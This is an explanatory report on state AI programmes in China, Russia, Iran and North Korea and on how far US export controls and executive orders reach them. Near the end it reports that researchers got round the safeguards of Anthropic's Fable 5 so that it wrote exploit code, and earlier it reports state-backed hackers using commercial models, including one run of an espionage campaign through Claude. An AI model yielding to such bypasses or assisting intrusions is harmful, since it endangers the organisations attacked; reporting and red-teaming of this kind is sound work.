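# State AI programmes outside Western rules, and the limits of export controls and executive orders

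## What state AI programmes need, and what it means to contain them

A state-sponsored AI programme is AI research, development or deployment that a government funds, directs or procures, whether in its own institutes or in nominally private firms. China runs by far the largest such programme outside Western-led AI rules, and Russia, Iran and North Korea run smaller ones. American and European lawmakers have no authority over these programmes, so since 2018 the United States, with growing help from allies, has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

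Experts disagree about whether containment works, partly because they define success differently. They also disagree about which inputs to an AI programme an outsider can withhold.

### Training, weights and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A number called a weight records the strength of each connection. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, developers train a network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result whenever the network makes a mistake. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds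 of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In early 2026 the computing for one such run cost about $500 million.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the training data or the developer's permission. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model; others publish the file for download, which makes the model "open-weight". *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

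Running a finished model, which is called inference, takes little hardware compared with training if only one copy is needed, perhaps a few dozen chips (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Serving a large public takes thousands. Amazon's cloud division has put inference at 90% of its workload, while Bengio and colleagues report that research and development takes most of what AI companies spend on computing. The two figures measure different things, because a cloud provider sees its customers' everyday use and an AI company also runs its own experiments. Inference also takes more computing than it used to, because developers now get better answers by letting a model work through intermediate steps first. A government short of chips might therefore train one very good model and still be unable to offer it to its ministries, army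 and public all at once.

### The other ingredients

Chips supply compute, the processing power used for training and inference. In 2020 the political scientist Ben Buchanan called compute, data and algorithms the "AI triad", and Sastry and colleagues add the people who combine them. AI programmes also need electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

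The triad has grown very fast. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about two and a half times. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. This wide range comes from a single 2024 estimate, but even its lower end means that a fixed stock of chips becomes more useful every year.

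### Why chips became the point of control

The first half of the argument for concentrating on chips is that compute drives capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. US officials were following this work closely, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), and in October 2022 they turned a broad effort against China's chip industry into one aimed explicitly at AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the chip controls as being far more about AI than about semiconductors. It puts the number of graphics processors used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000.

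The other half is practical. Chips are things. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them governable, and rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Can outsiders detect it? | Can a holder exclude others? | Can anyone measure it? | Do few suppliers control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
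| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the "low" for excluding others from algorithms is easy to understand. A firm can keep an algorithm secret, but once published it is easy to copy and no authority can recall the copies. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the method spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, until the government largely dismantled the rules by 2000. A chip, by contrast, can do only one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut others off by unplugging it.

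People are even harder to control. A democratic government can grant or refuse a visa, but it cannot decently forbid researchers to think or move, and inspectors cannot count talent. Researchers also choose where to go. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Electricity is physical and measurable, but a large state can generate its own, so other countries have little to withhold.

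Policymakers focused on chips because a few companies and countries dominate the supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells, for more than $100 million each. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, gives more recent figures. At the end of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share. The United States, Europe and Japan together create 89% of the value in chipmaking equipment. The 96% figure groups chips by designer, so it includes many American chips that China owns.

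Supporters of the controls usually conclude, as Feith does in a text published by the Hudson Institute, that compute is likely to be the decisive factor and that the United States and its allies have a substantial advantage in it. The American Action Forum argues more narrowly that China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, and that compute is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to control.

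*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators favour compute because it suits what they already do, which is to write export rules as numerical thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure. That convenience does not necessarily make compute the right target. Sastry and colleagues concede part of the point, since some specialised systems, including military ones, may be dangerous while needing very little compute. They also note that a satellite image may reveal a data centre without revealing what its owners run inside it. The objection seriously weakens any claim that chip controls cover military AI in general. It does much less to weaken the case for using them on frontier models, which still need enormous numbers of chips.

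### Two instruments, and how far they reach

An export control forbids the transfer of listed goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses, or requires a licence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that Congress has delegated this power to the executive, and that the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the rules that affect AI chips.

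An executive order is a written directive from the US president, usually to federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on powers Congress has granted (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A later president can generally revoke it.

Export controls and executive orders are both limited by jurisdiction, because a state can command the people and goods within its reach but not another state's government. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required American companies to notify the federal government of training runs above a set size. It placed no such duty on a laboratory in Beijing, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

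A government can be very forceful within its jurisdiction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. About five weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in Beijing, where the department could not impose a similar requirement.

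Beyond its own territory, the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and it can press its allies. According to AI Frontiers, China would probably have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if Washington had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. The decision was still the Dutch government's, and Washington had to persuade it. Against the Chinese state itself, the United States can legally only withhold something or penalise those who supply it.

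### What "outside Western frameworks" means

A state AI programme outside Western rules can still be bound by its own country's rules. Chinese law binds a Chinese ministry and its contractors, although American export law, the European Union's AI Act and the safety commitments of Western developers do not. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures on generative AI have imposed binding duties, including on content and training data, on firms that offer generative AI services to the public. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that Chinese policy documents also tie the promotion of open models to technical standards, compliance frameworks and intellectual-property rules.

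China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not all outside Western rules to the same degree. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues on their survey. The survey's list of these countries includes China but not the other three. The term "Western" is also loose, since Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all enforce chip restrictions.

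### Four meanings of "contain"

"Containment" entered American policy toward the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. In 1949 Congress passed a peacetime export control law, and the United States and its European allies set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate what they would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc. Jin and colleagues call the present restrictions on China "technological containment". The word now covers at least four aims.

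Denial is the most ambitious goal, because it means the other state never acquires the capability. For AI, this requires that the capability take more compute than the state can gather by any route and that nobody publish or leak the weights of a model that has it. Few analysts defend denial as a realistic goal for chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

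Delay means that the state reaches the same capability later. The American Action Forum argues that COCOM slowed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology without preventing it, and recommends that policymakers expect the same of chip controls. The growth rates above allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's compute and never adds to it, but learns of every improvement in algorithms. It can match the leader's present models in a little over three years if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, or in about fifteen months if it rises sixfold each year. By then the leader will have better models. The value of the delay depends on what the leading side does with the time, which a chip rule cannot determine.

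A limit on scale leaves the other state's capability in place but restricts how much of it that state can use. The difference between training and inference matters here. AI Frontiers separately assesses the quality of Chinese models, China's capacity to run them for many users, and its sales of AI infrastructure abroad. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* identifies a related assumption in US policy, that controls can confine Chinese AI competition to its home market. Open weights make that doubtful. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the controls constrain Chinese hardware but do nothing to stop Chinese open-weight models from competing worldwide, and a customer in a third country can run those models on American chips.

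A different aim is influence, where the other state keeps its programme but outsiders affect how it builds and uses its systems, such as what it tests before release or which military uses it forgoes. Governments might seek this through agreements or through conditions on what they sell. Rhodium Group sees a version of it in the American hope of making other countries dependent on US technology and then setting terms for access to compute. This conflicts with denial, because a country that has learned to do without American chips has no reason to accept conditions on them. Controls can also influence a programme in ways Washington did not intend. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers took up open-source AI more intensively around the times when the controls tightened, though the timing alone does not prove that the controls caused it.

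The same result can be evidence that the controls achieved one of these four aims and failed at another, so each aim has to be judged separately. If a Chinese model matches the best American one on a test, denial has failed for whatever that test measures, and the date of the match shows how long the delay was. The score does not show how many people China can serve with the model or what its government will do with it.

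## How China, Russia, Iran and North Korea run their AI programmes

Companies, not government laboratories, build China's best AI models. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The Communist Party leadership sets priorities, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns them into policy, and ministries, provinces and state-owned investors are supposed to carry it out. Russia has given the leading role to a state-controlled bank. Iran and North Korea publish far less, and the best evidence about their AI work relates to drones and hacking rather than large models.

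### China's plans

China's central AI policy document is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), better known as "AI Plus". Its main targets are for the use of smart devices and AI agents, which are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council also promised support for AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source software, and encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work. Ministries turn the policy into targets for each sector. The manufacturing version, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes a plan to select 1,000 model enterprises.

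Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, has defended this emphasis on use. Asia Times (2026) reports that he thinks China's advantage lies in its factories and cost-conscious business owners, and has never come from building the largest model. If so, an export control that keeps China from training the best model hurts China less than US officials might hope. But running AI across so many factories also takes a lot of chips.

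The *15th Five-Year Plan*, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. The plan covers high-performance AI chips, feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and government purchases of computing services. It also includes a brief commitment to explore routes to general AI.

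Kendra Schaefer argues in the same collection that the US chip controls have pushed planners to get more out of hardware China already owns. Local governments had rushed to build data centres with little regard for demand. By the measure Schaefer cites, only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs on shared cloud services, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Another contributor, Ben Murphy, finds that the plan contains many aspirations but few specifics, which makes it better evidence of Beijing's aims than of likely results.

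### State money

Two ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan (about $9 billion). Nearly all of it came from the third "Big Fund", the state's main vehicle for investing in chipmaking. The AI fund has been slow to invest. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) used company registrations and press reports to trace about 16 investments, but only about 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed spending after 21 months, less than a tenth of the fund's capital. The true sum is probably higher, because the tally has no figure for the fund's contribution to a financing round it led at Moonshot, which raised more than $3.5 billion.

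Other state funds have spread their money more widely. One, founded in 2017 by the internet regulator and the finance ministry, has backed at least 36 AI companies, including 13 that make AI chips.

DeepSeek raised little state money until its second financing round, in October 2026. State investors supplied 27% of that round's 105.5 billion yuan, up from 2% of the first round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed in Chinese. The state investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. DeepSeek doubled its target during the round, in part because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising, so some of the state money may pay for American-designed hardware.

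The vehicle for DeepSeek's second-round investors holds 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If they all paid the same price, the state's 27% share of that round comes to a little under 5% of DeepSeek.

The figure may still understate the state's role, because Chinese venture funds often invest government money themselves. China Money Network's *Beijing's Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China's Innovation Landscape* (2026) reports that state-linked investors accounted for over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022. That share covers the whole market, though, so it is weak evidence about any one AI company.

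### How officials steer private companies

A state investor can gain unusual rights from even a tiny stake. In 2021 one acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it a seat on a three-person board. A related investor took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

China now requires leading AI staff at private companies, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that in April 2026 the state planning agency and other bodies gave the AI developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun instructions about their funding.

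China also restricts its companies' purchases of foreign chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that officials approve some imports only if the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Pressure to use Chinese chips can hurt the companies it is meant to strengthen. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems.

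State inducements also matter in China's AI programme. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes how talent, funding and policy support have gathered around Beijing. In 2025, Z.ai also took money from the investment arms of several city governments, including Hangzhou and Chengdu.

### Binding rules at home

China regulated AI services earlier and in more detail than the United States did. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, in January 2023. The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

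Under the Interim Measures, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the developer to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first group of which concerns violations of "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from making the model refuse everything political in order to pass.

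These rules bind firms much more tightly than voluntary commitments bind American developers, but they mainly govern content. The Interim Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal research or military systems. The five-year plan promises stronger algorithm registration and security assessment. It also endorses what Angela Huyue Zhang, in the DigiChina collection, describes as "trigger-based regulation", where officials let a technology spread and step in once concrete harms appear.

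### Are the Chinese labs state programmes at all?

There is a good case for calling Chinese AI developers ordinary companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder Liang Wenfeng paid for its early work, and the state invested only after DeepSeek's models were famous. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes Liang as still in control after the first funding round.

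Chinese start-ups also complain of too little money, which suggests that the state does not pay for everything. China Money Network's *China's AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) compares their funding with the more than $380 billion of venture capital that American AI companies received between 2023 and 2026. It adds that state funds prefer later-stage companies. Many Chinese developers have gone public early because they needed the cash.

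The Chinese government also influences the labs through travel permits, chip quotas and instructions about funding, none of which depends on who owns the shares. The term "managed pluralism", from Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026), fits well because several companies compete, but within limits that officials can tighten. The labs are probably best seen as commercial firms that take part in a state programme. They choose most of their own research and products, but the government can overrule them on matters it considers strategic.

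The label makes little difference to chip controls, because the main restrictions apply to exports to China, whoever the buyer is. It matters more for blacklists of particular organisations, because an American official has to decide whether a company serves the Chinese military.

### Military-civil fusion in the procurement records

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to make civilian and military research and industry serve each other's needs. Deng Xiaoping asked arms makers to produce civilian goods in 1978. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence planning. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the new five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which is built around AI and autonomous systems.

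In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested how far the military-civil fusion policy is reflected in purchases. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, sorted them with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parents.

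Of those 338, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. CSET calls these "nontraditional vendors", and they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. Measured by money, the order is different:

| Type of supplier | Disclosed contract value | Average contract | Share of recorded bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
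| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

China's old defence industry still gets most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radar and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. Among suppliers that appear to be private, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation. The similar win rates are only weak evidence of real competition, because each notice lists at most the three strongest bidders.

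CSET sorted companies by how they describe themselves, and it expects that many of the nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. Its data also leave out classified purchases and some notices from early 2023. An earlier CSET study covered 343 contracts from 2020, but it sampled differently, so the two totals can't be compared to measure how fast the buying has grown. The newer data can be compared across years for May to December, when the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

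The size of the contracts is the most useful finding for containment. Those with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, roughly the cost of one frontier training run in early 2026. The PLA units in this dataset mostly bought applications such as drone simulators, data-processing software and decision aids. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* covers later research that found the same preference for quick, fairly cheap experiments over waiting for a breakthrough.

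Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET data are not under US sanctions. Blacklisting them all would be slow, and many also sell to civilians. In CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick says the range of technologies involved indicates America's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain" Chinese military modernisation.

The PLA can also start from models that others have published. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper in which Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, adapted Meta's openly released Llama model into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is very little for training a model. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

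More recently, the PLA has turned to Chinese models. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek's models. The PLA has also banned the company from bidding for a year because it submitted false documents, so the PLA's procurement is not always well run. The installation contracts also do not prove that soldiers rely on the models.

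### Russia

President Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, helped draft it and coordinates much of the civilian work. The state owns just over half the bank's shares. Sberbank develops the GigaChat family of models largely at its own expense, while the federal budget pays for university research centres and grants. The search company Yandex is the other main developer. The defence ministry has had its own AI department since 2022.

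Russia's AI ambitions are modest next to China's. Its revised strategy set a goal of one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) of supercomputing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would supply that at the numerical precision used to train AI, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.

Sanctions have hit this part of the programme hard. Before 2022 Sberbank built its supercomputers from Nvidia processors, and Russian chip designers had their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies cut off both supplies. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace. Russia also lost about 100,000 IT specialists in 2022, a tenth of the sector's workforce, according to an estimate its digital minister gave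 that December. Nobody can say exactly how much of Russia's weakness in large models comes from a lack of chips and how much from a lack of engineers and investors.

Published models fill part of the gap for Russia. Yandex disclosed in February 2025 that it had used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for training one of its models. A month earlier, the Kremlin had published Putin's order for the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

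Russia has had more success with drones. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems in 2022 and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington identified an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer for robots and cameras, in the Lancet attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a newer drone, the V2U, used a later Jetson module inside a Chinese minicomputer to navigate and pick out targets. Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing Western suppliers, but it published pictures of the parts, and its report is consistent with the earlier findings.

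A module like this helps a drone operate despite jamming. An ordinary attack drone depends on a pilot's radio link and satellite navigation, and Ukrainian jammers can block both. With a computer on board, the drone can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Near the target, where jamming is strongest, a small neural network finds an object in the image, follows it from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. It is uncertain how well this works, because parts recovered from a drone show what it carried but not how often it chose the right target.

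### Iran and North Korea

The evidence for these two states is thin, mainly official announcements, academic papers, wreckage, and American technology companies' reports on the misuse of their products. There are no procurement data comparable to CSET's, and nobody outside has a reliable figure for spending or the number of AI chips in either country.

Iran's AI policy has come from the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which approved a national AI document in 2024, and from the vice-presidency for science, which showed a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Universities do much of the civilian research, while the Revolutionary Guards and companies linked to the defence ministry build the drones. The basic Shahed-136 drone, which Russia has used in very large numbers, needs no machine learning because it flies to coordinates entered before launch, but it does need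 foreign electronics. CNN reported in January 2023 that 40 of the 52 components Ukraine had removed from one Shahed came from American manufacturers.

North Korea's party and army direct all significant research, and state universities and institutes carry it out. A 2024 study of the country's scientific publications for 38 North, an American website on North Korea, found machine learning applied to nuclear reactor safety and a simulated battle, among other things. In March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un watching a test of what it called AI-equipped attack drones and saying that unmanned systems and AI should have top priority. No outsider has examined those drones. United Nations sanctions have forbidden sales of electrical equipment to the country since 2017, so a large domestic computing cluster is unlikely, though the country could have smuggled in a few hundred processors.

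Hacking is better documented, because the hackers often used American models whose owners could see what they typed. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to all four states were using language models for research, translation and help with code, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Google's security researchers reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest state-backed users of its Gemini model. North Koreans' uses included drafting job applications for a scheme in which they take remote IT jobs abroad under false names and send the wages home. Google found that Gemini helped the groups work faster but did not give them new kinds of attack.

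That judgement was out of date by November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. AI companies can only report on their own customers, and hackers who run a downloaded model leave no record with the company that made it. The known cases for Iran and North Korea are therefore a minimum.

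None of this hacking required the sponsoring state to own advanced chips. It borrowed someone else's, through an account that the provider could close.

### Large models and small ones

The four programmes depend on very different kinds of hardware. A frontier model needs a large data centre, while a drone needs one light, low-power chip. Nvidia's smallest current Jetson module uses at most 25 watts, and in December 2024 the company cut the price of a kit containing it to $249. The neural network on it can be tiny. YOLO, a widely used family of programs for finding objects in images, has versions with about three million weights, roughly a millionth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. A developer can train one of these versions on a single desktop graphics card.

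A rule that restricts only the fastest chips therefore has almost no effect on this kind of military AI. The United States bans exports of the small modules to Russia, Iran and North Korea, as it does for most electronics. But factories, farms and hobbyists around the world buy the same modules, and a suitcase can hold enough to equip a few hundred drones. Enforcement can raise the price and interrupt supplies, but it has not kept these parts out of Russian weapons.

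The language models that a headquarters might use to summarise reports or translate intercepted calls fall in between. They run on a few dozen good chips, so export controls matter somewhat more, especially if thousands of officers want to use the system at once.

Large models can also help build small ones, by labelling training images or writing the drone's software. A state that falls behind at the frontier may lose some of that help, but probably not much, because many capable models are free to download.

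## What executive orders and domestic laws can reach

The powers Congress has given federal agencies mostly cover people, companies and goods with some tie to the United States. Any presidential order aimed at a Chinese lab therefore has to work through somebody else, usually an American firm.

### How an order becomes a duty

When an executive order changes what companies must do, the president relies on a statute, tells a department to act under it and usually sets a deadline. The department then writes a regulation, or sends surveys or letters to particular companies. A company that refuses is breaking the statute, and faces whatever penalties Congress attached to it. Three statutes do most of this work in AI policy:

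| Statute | What it allows | What it requires first | Use in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Demanding information from companies about industry's ability to support national defence | No declared emergency | The 2023 duty to report large training runs |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking or regulating transactions in which foreigners have an interest | A declared national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Limits on investment in Chinese AI |
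| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring licences to send goods, software or technology abroad, or to release technology to foreigners at home | No declared emergency | The chip rules, and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic |

Courts can stop an agency that goes beyond its statute. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers act does not let a president impose tariffs. When a new president revokes a predecessor's order, regulations already in force remain in effect until the agency withdraws them.

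### The October 2023 order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest models. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs go well below full speed, so a month is more realistic.

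An earlier order had delegated the necessary powers to the Commerce Department, which had passed them to BIS. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed making the survey routine (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS wanted to know who held a model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do dangerous things. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

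The proposed duty applied to a "covered U.S. person", meaning an American citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under American law (including its foreign branches), or any person located in the United States. DeepSeek is a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, so it would have had no such duty to BIS.

DeepSeek would probably have had no obligations for V3, its best-known model of the time, even if it had been in California. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion weights for each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

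Biden's order did include one way to reach foreign labs. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Because these were dealings with foreigners, Biden used the emergency powers act for this part of the order and notified Congress in *House Document 118-75*. The rules would have covered a Hangzhou lab that trained such a model on rented American servers, but not one that used its own chips.

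President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was item 2(ggg) in a long list of Biden's orders that Trump cancelled together, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The quarterly reporting and cloud rules were not yet final, so they never took effect.

### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, required the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing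 it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days for that period, while some in the industry wanted 14.

Under section 3(c) of the order, the framework cannot be read as a compulsory licensing scheme. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one anyway without authority from an existing or new statute. A weakness of a voluntary scheme is that developers can stay out, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

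Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

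Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

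The government learned of Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The directive was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Because it took effect immediately, Anthropic disabled both models for Americans too.

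The letter's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act, not the order of 2 June. The Act allows the Commerce Department to privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it had never sent one this broad.

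*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how that rule justified cutting off Canadians.

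Mayer Brown also found no precedent for treating access to a model over the internet as an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

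The severity of the bypass is disputed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its test covered only the reported technique, so it can't rule out a more serious, undiscovered bypass. But if the result is right, the letter denied foreigners an ability that a Beijing company was already supplying.

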